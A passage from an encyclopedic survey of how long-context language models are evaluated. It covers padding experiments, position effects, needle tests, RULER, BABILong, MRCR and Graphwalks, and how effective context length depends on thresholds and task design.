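Models that reason at length before answering have since nearly solved the dataset. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores for the 3,000-token versions:

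| Model | Accuracy at 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 97.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97.7% |
| o3-mini | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 82.0% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost at most 2.1 points to length. Phi-4 and GPT-4o, which do not reason at length by default, still did much worse when the evidence was scattered, but its placement made no difference to the three reasoning models. The report suggests that training on long chains of reasoning taught these models to handle longer inputs. FLenQA can measure little more about such models at its original lengths.

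### Harder questions and inputs of 128,000 tokens

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer inputs and harder questions in *LongReason*. They started with short multiple-choice questions on reading comprehension, logic and mathematics. GPT-4o separated each one into background information and a final question, rewrote the background as several independent passages, and checked that the rewritten question meant the same as the original. The 794 questions that passed take an average of 4.47 reasoning steps. The researchers then scattered the passages among irrelevant ones, which a language model had rewritten so that their style would not distinguish them from the relevant passages.

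Comparing scores on the padded versions with scores on the original question would mix the effect of rewriting with the effect of length. Ling and colleagues tested the original question, the rewritten question without padding, and the padded versions, so the two effects can be measured separately. The last column shows the change in percentage points from the unpadded rewritten version to 128,000 tokens.

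| Model | Original | Rewritten, no padding | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Change with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4% | 84.1% | 77.8% | 78.8% | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 85.6% | 77.3% | 73.4% | −12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 78.2% | 73.0% | 66.0% | −12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.2% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 69.5% | −16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8% | 74.3% | 68.2% | 48.3% | −26.0 |

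GPT-4o scored 17 points lower at 128,000 tokens than on the original question, but it lost almost 5 of those points before the researchers added any padding. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell when padding brought the input to 8,000 tokens, but it fell no further when the input grew to sixteen times that length. The first 8,000 tokens also separated passages that had been next to each other, so dispersion may account for part of that early loss.

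Ling and colleagues examined 20 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong answers at 128,000 tokens and attributed 3 to missing information and the other 17 to faulty reasoning. This suggests that the model usually found the evidence. It does not show that length caused the faulty reasoning, because the model also got 16% of the rewritten questions wrong without padding.

### Position and distance

Adding 99,000 tokens of detective fiction after the plum cake recipe leaves the recipe at the start of the input, far from a question at the end. Adding the same text before the recipe puts the recipe next to the question. The inputs are the same length, but a model may handle one better than the other.

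*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made the effect of position on accuracy a standard concern. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts that the earlier paper's experiments placed the document containing the answer at different points among distractor documents. In another task, models had to look up a value in a long list of keys and values. Every model tested was sensitive to position. Accuracy was highest when the needed item was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle.

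The effect of the evidence's position varies with the model and the input length. *InfiniteBench* found no consistent trend. *HELMET* (2024) tested six positions in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the evidence was near the end. In long inputs, models often scored higher with evidence in the middle than at the start. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a position that is easy at one length will be easy at every length.

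The question's position also affects scores. In LongReason, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 78.8% at 128,000 tokens with the question after the text and 66.7% with the question before it. GPT-4o dropped from 73.4% to 66.0% with the same change, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score hardly changed. Beyond 8,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score barely changed with length in either arrangement, but the scores for the two arrangements differed by 9 to 12 points.

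### Failing with the evidence in hand

A model might do worse on long inputs because it cannot find the evidence, or because it cannot use what it finds. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the first explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and question, put the evidence in one block at the start to make it easy to find, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of padding between it and the question at the end.

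The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and HumanEval (programming). A fourth task, VarSum, lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. In a separate run, the researchers told the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure.

With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, the same number as without padding. But its accuracy on those 1,000 problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, where guessing would score 25%. On VarSum, its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, although it could still recite 83% of the problems.

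The recitation test shows that a model can copy the evidence when told to, but it doesn't show that the model consulted the evidence when answering. This matters most for MMLU, where the exam question came before the padding, the answer options came after it, and the instructions asked only for the number of an option. Llama could have overlooked the exam question when answering and still recited it perfectly when told to. The claim of perfect retrieval also doesn't hold for Mistral-7B, the other open model, whose recitation score on MMLU was 29 points lower at 30,000 tokens, close to its limit of 32,000.

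Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace to reduce distraction. They also moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, so the evidence was next to the question at every length. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding.

| Model and task | Essays between evidence and question | Whitespace between them | Whitespace before both |
|---|---|---|---|
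| Llama, VarSum | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 |

Whitespace lowered scores less than essays in every row, so the content of the padding accounts for part of the loss. On some tasks, the distance between the evidence and the question accounts for another part. Llama's loss on VarSum shrank from 48 to 20 points when the evidence was next to the question, but its loss on MMLU was about 20 points wherever the whitespace was.

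When a Transformer processes a token, it draws on the earlier tokens and gives each a weight, called attention. In the final step, Du and colleagues masked the padding by setting its weights to zero. The model could then use only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the masked tokens still counted toward each later token's position number. A question after 30,000 masked tokens had a position number more than 30,000 higher than the start of the evidence.

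| Task and model | Accuracy without padding | 3,750 masked tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum, Llama | 97.0% | −11.0 | −35.0 | −24.0 | −50.0 |
| VarSum, Mistral | 66.0% | −5.0 | −11.0 | −19.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 86.1% | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 64.5% | −2.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 |
| MMLU, Llama | 62.8% | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 |
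| MMLU, Mistral | 53.8% | −4.7 | −7.5 | −11.0 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval, Llama | 57.3% | −5.5 | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 |
| HumanEval, Mistral | 34.8% | −7.3 | −8.5 | −10.4 | −7.9 |

Every score fell at every length, but the size of the drop varied erratically, partly because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They conclude that input length can hurt performance even without retrieval failures or distraction.

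Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o still solved every VarSum problem and lost 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 also solved every VarSum problem and lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, but it gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The study's Claude figures are unreliable because it lists identical results for two unrelated tasks, which is probably a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the masking experiment on commercial models because it requires access to a model's internal calculations.

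### Reciting the evidence into a new prompt

Du and colleagues tested a remedy that removes the extra text before the model answers. The model first copies the relevant passages out of the long input. A new prompt then gives it only those passages and the question. In the plum cake example, the second prompt would contain the baking instruction and the question, but none of the detective fiction.

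On GSM8K with essays as padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy at 26,250 tokens from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy without any padding, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so not all of the benefit comes from shortening the input. Even so, the drop in accuracy from the unpadded version to the longest one shrank from 35.1 points to 9.5. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER.

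This result leaves open why the models failed, because the remedy both removes the padding and makes the model find and repeat the evidence, which it might not have done otherwise. InfiniteBench's context recalling, which asks a model to repeat the relevant code before looking for an error, improved GPT-4's score with the long input still in place. The remedy also depends on accurate copying, because the model can't recover a needed passage in the second step if the first step omits it.

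### The dispute over masked padding

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking experiment and drew a different conclusion. The result held on MMLU, where two other open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. Liu then compared masked text with the same text left visible, a control that the original study lacked.

This comparison used a needle test. The input contains, for example, the secret code of the river, and the model must complete a sentence with that code. The neutral padding consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B got 96% to 99% right with the padding visible but only 48% to 54% with it masked. Hiding irrelevant text should not make a task harder. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers,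 which never occurs in training. If so, the drop does not measure the effect of input length.

Du and colleagues' own figures contain a similar sign. On HumanEval, Llama lost more with masked padding (50.0 points) than with visible whitespace (31.7), although masking should have removed any distraction the whitespace caused.

Whitespace is also a poor control. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without padding and 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text. It scored 53.9% when Liu masked that text and 36.0% with whitespace. Du and colleagues chose whitespace because it carries little information, but almost nothing people write contains thousands of consecutive spaces.

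Liu's findings weaken but do not refute the claim that length alone causes the drop in performance. The needle test requires no reasoning, and the models in it had at most three billion parameters. On MMLU, Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens. The findings therefore do not explain Llama's 24.2-point loss with essays, which are visible, ordinary prose. That loss could come from length, from the content of the essays, or from both. Liu accepts that length may impair reasoning even when it does not impair retrieval.

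### What the padding contains

When Liu replaced the neutral text with sentences that had the same form as the evidence, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The way a model distributes attention offers a possible reason. The weights add up to a fixed total, so the evidence gets the share

share = w / (w + W)

where w is the strength of the match between the evidence and what the model is looking for, and W is the combined strength of everything else. Suppose w is 1,000 and each padding token has a strength of 0.01. Then 30,000 padding tokens add only 300 to the total, and the evidence keeps 1,000/1,300, or 77%, of the attention. A single rival passage with a strength of 1,000 would cut the share to 50% even without padding.

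Liu measured this share in 126,473 trials with five small models. On a logarithmic scale, it explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the added text hurt, and input length explained 2% to 8%. These are correlations, since Liu did not change the attention directly.

Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a sentence and 25% to 52% with one. But a second code contradicts the evidence, which Levy and colleagues do not allow, and leaves the question without a single right answer. Sentences that shared only the form of the evidence lowered accuracy little, consistent with the surprisingly small effect of similar text in FLenQA.

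*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested larger models (Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemma) with unrelated padding and with text that had the same subject, the same format or nearly identical names, all at matched lengths. Claude scored 11 points lower with text in the same format than with unrelated text, the only difference too large to attribute easily to chance. That figure is less certain because many of the longer requests to Claude failed and were left out of the analysis.

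Researchers also use padding to check whether length explains a decline they suspect has another cause. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) studies what happens when one prompt asks a model to process many items. Padding each item from about 136 to 326 tokens left success rates broadly similar, which suggests that the number of items matters more than the length of the prompt. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested four kinds of padding before and after questions about Korean spelling with up to 100 options. Length was not a problem for every model, but some did much worse when the padding was English text. A researcher who used only English padding could have mistaken this sensitivity to English for an effect of length.

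### Padding tests on models of 2026

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. The average accuracy of GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested, changed by less than one point on each benchmark (from −0.9 to +0.6). But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on one set of factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on a set of science questions.

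Individual questions changed far more than the averages. For each question, Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers without padding and 20 with it, and calculated the change in the proportion correct. They then averaged the sizes of these changes, ignoring whether each was a gain or a loss:

instability = average of |accuracy with padding − accuracy without padding|

If padding raises accuracy by 20 points on one question and lowers it by 20 on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points. Answers also vary by chance without padding, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of that variation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2. The questions on which one model lost accuracy were almost unrelated to those on which another did, so researchers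 cannot find a model's worst-affected questions by testing a different model.

These models answered without extended reasoning, or with as little as their settings allowed. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested models that reason at length and found larger losses. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions, and labelled the plays as old data so models could easily recognise them as irrelevant.

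| Model | Mathematics, no padding | Mathematics, padded | Science, no padding | Science, padded | Reasoning tokens per mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 23,090 → 19,879 |
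| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% | 29,615 → 23,380 |

The subject of the padding made little difference here. With mathematical lemmas and proofs instead of Shakespeare's plays, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% on the olympiad problems and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0%, each within half a point of its score with the plays.

All five models reasoned less when the input contained padding. Rodionov and colleagues found that the models cut mainly the checking that follows a first answer. In one experiment, they removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains of reasoning and let Qwen3-32B continue. The model stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without padding, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding before the same problem and reasoning. With the padding, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" less often.

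Telling the models to check everything again recovered part of the loss, and more of it once the padding was removed. Gemma's score on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the input and to 71.8% without them, close to its base score of 72.7%. Du and colleagues got a similar result by moving the evidence to a new prompt.

Shorter reasoning is probably not the whole cause of the drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3, a small open model, on examples with padding, after which it reasoned almost as long with 32,000 tokens of padding as without. Padding still lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a drop from 94.5% to 91.4% before the extra training.

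## Tests that can be generated at any length

A padding experiment lengthens an existing question. A program can instead write the whole test, including the evidence, padding, question and answer, at any length a researcher chooses. When context windows grow, the researcher only has to change one number. Testing a model at several lengths gives a curve of scores, which researchers often reduce to the effective context length, the longest input at which the model still scores above a stated threshold. Both the curve and the effective length depend heavily on the task the program generates.

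### Passkeys and needles

Mohtashami and Jaggi's passkey test of 2023 is the simplest design, and InfiniteBench includes a version of it. To build one item, a program takes these steps:

1. It draws a random number and puts it in a sentence.
2. It subtracts the length of the instructions, the sentence and the question from the target length.
3. It fills the remaining space with padding.
4. It inserts the sentence at a chosen position and puts the question at the end.
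5. It stores the number as the correct answer.

The padding is a few short sentences, such as "The grass is green", repeated. If one repetition takes 25 tokens and the rest of the item takes 100, an item of 8,000 tokens needs 316 repetitions and an item of 128,000 tokens needs 5,116. Only the number of repetitions changes. No model can have learned the random number in training.

Greg Kamradt's needle test, also from 2023, used essays by Paul Graham as padding and a sentence about San Francisco as the needle. It varied both the input length and the position of the needle. Developers usually show the results as a grid with one coloured cell for each combination, and a strong model's grid is entirely green. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) criticises the original test for using the same needle in every cell, which makes the whole grid depend on how easy that one sentence is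 to find, and for relying on GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Later versions draw new needles at random and check whether the reply contains the right number.

By 2024 simple retrieval tests could no longer separate good models from weak ones. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and nearly all scored almost perfectly on simple retrieval within their stated windows. LWM-7B, a small open model with a stated window of a million tokens, scored 100% at every length, as did GPT-4. The database company Chroma warns that people often take such scores as evidence that a model performs equally well at every length on other tasks. In its tests of 18 models, performance became less reliable as inputs grew.

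### The thirteen tasks in RULER

Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA built RULER to test more than simple retrieval. Its needles are sentences that each assign a "special magic number" (the value) to a word (the key), and the question names the key and asks for the value. The program can change how many needles there are, how many of them the model must report, and whether the values are seven-digit numbers or 32-digit codes. The standard version of RULER fixes these settings in 13 tasks.

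| Task | Standard setting | What increases with input length |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle (3 versions) | One needle in repeated sentences or essays | Padding |
| Several keys | Four needles, one of them needed | Padding |
| Several keys, no other text (2 versions) | The whole input consists of needles, one of them needed | Distractors |
| Several values | Four numbers for the same key, all needed | Padding |
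| Several queries | Four keys, all needed | Padding |
| Variable tracking | One chain with four hops | Padding |
| Common words | Ten words that appear 30 times each, among words that appear three times each | Number of rarer words |
| Frequent words | The three most frequent words in a coded text | Number of words to count |
| Question answering (2 versions) | Questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA, two existing datasets | Paragraphs from the same dataset |

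In variable tracking, the program scatters statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the padding. The model must name every variable that has the value 12345. Each statement that passes the value to another variable is a hop, so the standard chain of four hops has five variables. The number of hops is the same at every input length, which keeps the reasoning depth constant.

The two counting tasks stand in for summarisation, because the evidence makes up much of the input. For the frequent-words task, the program chooses how often each invented word appears with the formula

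frequency of the k-th word = N × k^(−α) / ζ(α)

where N is the total number of words, α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α) is a constant that makes them add up to N. RULER sets α to 2, for which ζ(α) is about 1.645. The most frequent "word" is only a row of dots that the model has to ignore, so the correct answers are the second, third and fourth words. In a text of 10,000 words they appear about 1,520, 675 and 380 times, and the next word appears 243 times. A lower α brings these frequencies closer together and makes the task harder.

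For the question-answering tasks, the program adds paragraphs from the same dataset to the ones that contain the answer. Answering a SQuAD question takes one paragraph, while answering a HotpotQA question requires combining facts from more than one.

Hsieh and colleagues generate 500 new items for each task at each length. The items at 4,000 and 128,000 tokens are different, but the same program draws them at random with the same settings, so when only the padding grows, the change in score is due almost entirely to length. They chose tasks that most models did well on at 4,000 tokens to avoid low base scores. To reduce the problems with answer format that affected ZeroSCROLLS and InfiniteBench, they supply the opening words of the reply and count how many of the expected answers appear in it.

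The table shows that this reasoning does not apply to all 13 tasks. When the whole input consists of needles, a longer input contains more needles that a model could confuse with the right one. Counting common words takes more work in a longer list, and experiments with separate settings for length and complexity address this problem. The paragraphs added in the question-answering tasks can also resemble the evidence.

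Hsieh and colleagues varied some settings further with Yi-34B, an open model with a 200,000-token window, on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. The model was almost perfect at finding a single needle in essays. When needles filled the whole input, its accuracy at 256,000 tokens was about 40 points lower, and it often returned a number located near the right one in the input. Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. Adding hops in variable tracking also lowered its score, especially on longer inputs.

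A low RULER score at 128,000 tokens can mean that a model has stopped doing the task, rather than that it counts or searches badly. The common-words task asks for the most frequent words in a list, and each item starts with one solved example. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output on this task was text copied from that example, although it never did this on short inputs. Mistral-7B sometimes ignored the list and answered with words that are common in English, such as "the" and "a". On the question-answering tasks, Yi-34B's score on long inputs approached its score when it was given no paragraphs.

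### Reading an effective length from the scores

RULER averages a model's scores on the 13 tasks at each length and compares the average with a threshold of 85.6%. The threshold is the score of Llama-2-7B, an older open model, at 4,000 tokens, the longest input it accepts. The table gives the averages for six of the 17 models.

| Model | Stated window | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
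|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| GLM4-9B | 1 million | 94.7 | 92.8 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 128,000 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3-70B (Gradient) | 1 million | 95.1 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 |
| LWM-7B | 1 million | 82.3 | 78.4 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 |

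GPT-4's effective length is the last length in its row before the score falls below the threshold of 85.6. It scored 87.0 at 64,000 tokens and 81.2 at 128,000, so its effective length is 64,000 tokens, half the stated window. RULER tested no lengths in between, but a straight line between the two scores would cross the threshold at about 79,000 tokens.

Gemini 1.5 Pro stays above the threshold throughout, so its effective length is more than 128,000 tokens. LWM-7B starts below it, so its effective length is under 4,000 tokens, even though the model found a single hidden number every time at 128,000 tokens. All 17 models have stated windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and ten were above the threshold at that length.

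Small differences in score can cause large differences in effective length. Gradient's version of Llama-3-70B scores 0.2 points below the threshold at 32,000 tokens, so its effective length is 16,000. The average at each length is calculated from 6,500 items, and chance could move it by up to about 0.9 points either way, so another run with new items could double the effective length to 32,000.

The threshold itself is a convention. A researcher could just as well choose 80% or 90%, or define the threshold for each model as 85% of its own score at 4,000 tokens. Applying these rules to the scores above gives quite different results:

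| Model | 85.6% (RULER) | 80% | 90% | 85% of own score at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| GLM4-9B | 64,000 | 128,000 or more | 16,000 | 128,000 or more |
| Qwen2-72B | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Llama-3-70B (Gradient) | 16,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| LWM-7B | Under 4,000 | 4,000 | Under 4,000 | 16,000 |

GLM4-9B's effective length ranges from 16,000 to at least 128,000 tokens depending on the threshold, because its scores decline slowly and stay near the thresholds over a wide range of input lengths. Qwen2-72B's effective length does not change with the threshold, because its score drops by more than 14 points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The relative threshold favours models that do badly on short inputs. LWM-7B scores lower at 4,000 tokens than GLM4-9B does at 128,000, but its effective length under the relative threshold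 is 16,000 tokens.

Hsieh and colleagues also rank the models by weighted averages, which do not need a threshold. In one version the weights rise from 1 at 4,000 tokens to 6 at 128,000, to represent users whose inputs are mostly long, and in the other they fall from 6 to 1 over the same range. Qwen2-72B ranks fourth when short inputs count most and ninth when long ones do.

The average depends on the choice of tasks, whichever rule a researcher uses. Eight of RULER's 13 tasks are needle tests. A model with perfect scores on those eight could average only 62.6% on the other five and still pass the threshold.

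### Facts hidden in books

BABILong uses almost the same threshold as RULER but gives much shorter effective lengths. It is based on bAbI, a set of 20 tasks published in 2016. For each item, a program simulates characters who move between rooms and handle objects, and writes one short sentence for each event, such as "Mary traveled to the office." A second program spreads these sentences, in their original order, through text from a book, adding more of the book until the input reaches the chosen length. Kuratov and colleagues provide versions of up to 10 million tokens.

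The simplest task asks where someone is, which takes one fact. A two-fact question might ask where the milk is after Mary has picked it up and walked to the hallway. The model has to connect the two events and keep track of their order, since Mary may have walked somewhere else afterwards. The number of simulated events stays the same as the input gets longer, so a longer version only adds book text, which moves the facts further apart.

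Kuratov and colleagues call accuracy above 85% satisfactory and accuracy below 30% a complete failure, and they note that other uses may need other limits. They apply the limits to each task separately rather than to an average. The results for three models that both studies tested show how much the task matters:

| Model | Effective length on RULER | BABILong, one fact | BABILong, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
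| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Over 128,000 | 64,000 | Satisfactory only without book text |
| GPT-4 | 64,000 | 16,000 | Satisfactory only without book text |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64,000 | 16,000 | Not satisfactory even without book text |

The two studies used slightly different versions of GPT-4, and possibly of Gemini, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The thresholds can't explain it either, since they were nearly the same (85.6% and 85%). Most of the 34 models in BABILong were satisfactory on one-fact questions only up to 4,000 tokens. On questions that required three facts, no model reached 80%.

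Much of that last result reflects task difficulty rather than length. Without any added book text, the median model answered 99% of the one-fact questions correctly, 64% of the two-fact questions and 38% of the three-fact questions. A model that starts at 38% is within 8 points of the 30% threshold for complete failure. The one-fact task is therefore the best of the three for measuring the effect of length. The other two mainly show that tracking several events is hard for these models in a text of any length.

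Kuratov and colleagues conclude that popular models effectively use only 10% to 20% of their context. For GPT-4, the figure is 12.5%, or 16,000 of 128,000 tokens. The percentage depends on the size of the window as well as on performance, so doubling a model's window without changing its answers would halve the percentage.

In the first of two further experiments, a search program picked out the passages that best matched the question and gave only those to the model. The model got about 60% of one-fact questions right at any length, but did worse than random guessing on questions with two or three facts. A search for the milk finds the sentence in which Mary picks it up, but can miss the sentence about the hallway because it doesn't mention milk.

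In the second experiment, Kuratov and colleagues trained small models on the tasks. One of them combined GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters, with a memory that carries information from one segment of text to the next. They trained it on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, and its accuracy was still high at 10 million. A later variant reached 50 million. Both outperformed GPT-4 on these tasks, although GPT-4 is far more capable in general. Kuratov and colleagues point out that generated facts cannot leak into training data the way published novels can. But a developer can generate any number of practice items, and these results show how much training on them can raise a score.

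### Needles that share no words with the question

The needles in RULER nearly repeat the question. If the question is about the special magic number for a certain word, the needle contains that phrase and that word, so a model can find it by matching words, with little understanding of the surrounding text.

NoLiMa, a needle test that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes this shortcut. According to Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, its needles are designed to share as few words as possible with the rest of the input, and its distractors are similar in meaning to the relevant text. The word overlap between needle and question matters most. For example, if the needle is "Marta's flat looks out on the Eiffel Tower" and the question is which character lives in Paris, the two share no important word.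 To connect them, a model has to use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris while it searches the text.

This makes the question only slightly harder on a short input, since almost any model that receives the needle alone will name Marta. On a long input, the model has to find the one sentence out of thousands that implies something about Paris. BABILong's search program failed for much the same reason when the sentence about the hallway did not mention milk. A good score on RULER's needle tasks therefore does not guarantee a good score on NoLiMa at the same length, and an effective length measured on one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

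### Multi-round co-reference resolution

Developers have gradually replaced simple needle tests in their model announcements. Mai and Attia listed the long-context results that developers had published for about ten leading models by September 2025. Amazon reported results on a needle test and one ZeroSCROLLS task for two of its Nova models, and Meta reported results on a needle test and a translation test for Llama 4. Google reported results on multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI reported results on MRCR and Graphwalks for GPT-4.1.

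MRCR first appeared in Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. The *Michelangelo* benchmark developed it further the same year, and OpenAI released its own version in 2025. The input is a long invented conversation in which a user asks a model for poems, essays and other short texts on many topics, sometimes repeating a request exactly. At the end, the model being tested has to reproduce one of the replies word for word, for example the third of eight poems about plums.

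The eight poems are the needles, and the test's name usually states their number. Each is also a distractor for the other seven, because they share a form and topic and differ only in their wording and their place in the conversation. A model that finds all eight but loses track of their order can only guess, and would be right an eighth of the time. The program lengthens the item by adding other requests and replies, while the number of identical requests stays the same. A fall in the score therefore reflects the longer conversation, the greater distances within it, and any confusion that the added poems and essays cause.

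The number of needles strongly affects difficulty. GPT-5 scored 95.2% with two needles and inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, according to *OpenAI-MRCR*, a public leaderboard from LLM Stats. Developers now mostly report the version with eight needles. The March 2026 survey *Long Context Benchmarks* collected results for inputs near a million tokens, and OpenAI has since published higher scores for two newer models.

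| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | Longest inputs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% (1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% (1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million) |

Scores in the longest band rose from 36.6% to 96.3% across three OpenAI models within a year. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points between the two bands, while GPT-6 Astra lost less than 4. The test can now barely distinguish the best models at these lengths, and their developers will need more needles or a different task to find a decline.

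Comparisons between companies are less certain. OpenAI's longest band includes inputs only a little over half a million tokens long, while the figures for Claude and Gemini are for a million. Companies also use different tokenizers. OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning effort, so a model's two scores may come from different settings, in which case the difference between them is not purely an effect of length.

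A model's score curve can also look better because it ends at a shorter length. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 seemed nearly perfect on needle tests, with 98.2% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Its context window held only 256,000 tokens, so it had no scores beyond that length. GPT-5.4 had a window of a million tokens, and its low score in the longest band made it look worse than GPT-5.2.

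### Graphwalks

Graphwalks replaces prose with a graph, a set of points joined by connections. The input lists the connections, and the model has to follow them. Suppose the list contains these five:

B → D, A → B, C → E, A → C, D → F

One possible question is which points are exactly two steps from A. The first step leads from A to B and C, and the second leads from those points to the answer, D and E. Finding all the points one step away before moving on to the next step is called breadth-first search.

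The order of the list makes the task harder. B → D comes first, before any sign that A leads to B, so someone reading from start to finish would not yet know that this connection matters and would have to return to it. Jain and Velingker similarly note that a single pass through the graph in sequence is not enough, which distinguishes Graphwalks from ordinary questions that chain several facts. The list also has no irrelevant prose to skip, and the unneeded connections look exactly like the needed ones, much as in the RULER tasks that consist entirely of needles.

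Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that both models scored 79.4% on breadth-first search with a million tokens, compared with 68.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 score is an average of five trials at the highest reasoning effort. These figures come from a copy of the card's benchmark table on the wiki jc-aiwiki.

These scores show that the newer models are better at this task with very long lists. Without baseline scores on short lists, we can't tell how much length lowers either model's performance. Even with those scores, comparing short and long lists would be fair only if the longer list did not also require the model to follow more connections.

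## Experiments that set length and complexity separately

A padding experiment lengthens the input without changing the task. Researchers can also make the task harder while keeping the input length fixed, and a test that allows both can show whether length or difficulty lowers a model's score more. RULER's settings for needles and hops already allow a simple version of this. Since 2025, researchers have built such tests around counting, arithmetic, logic puzzles and sorted words, but in most of them a setting meant to change one property also changes another.

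### How the required work grows with length

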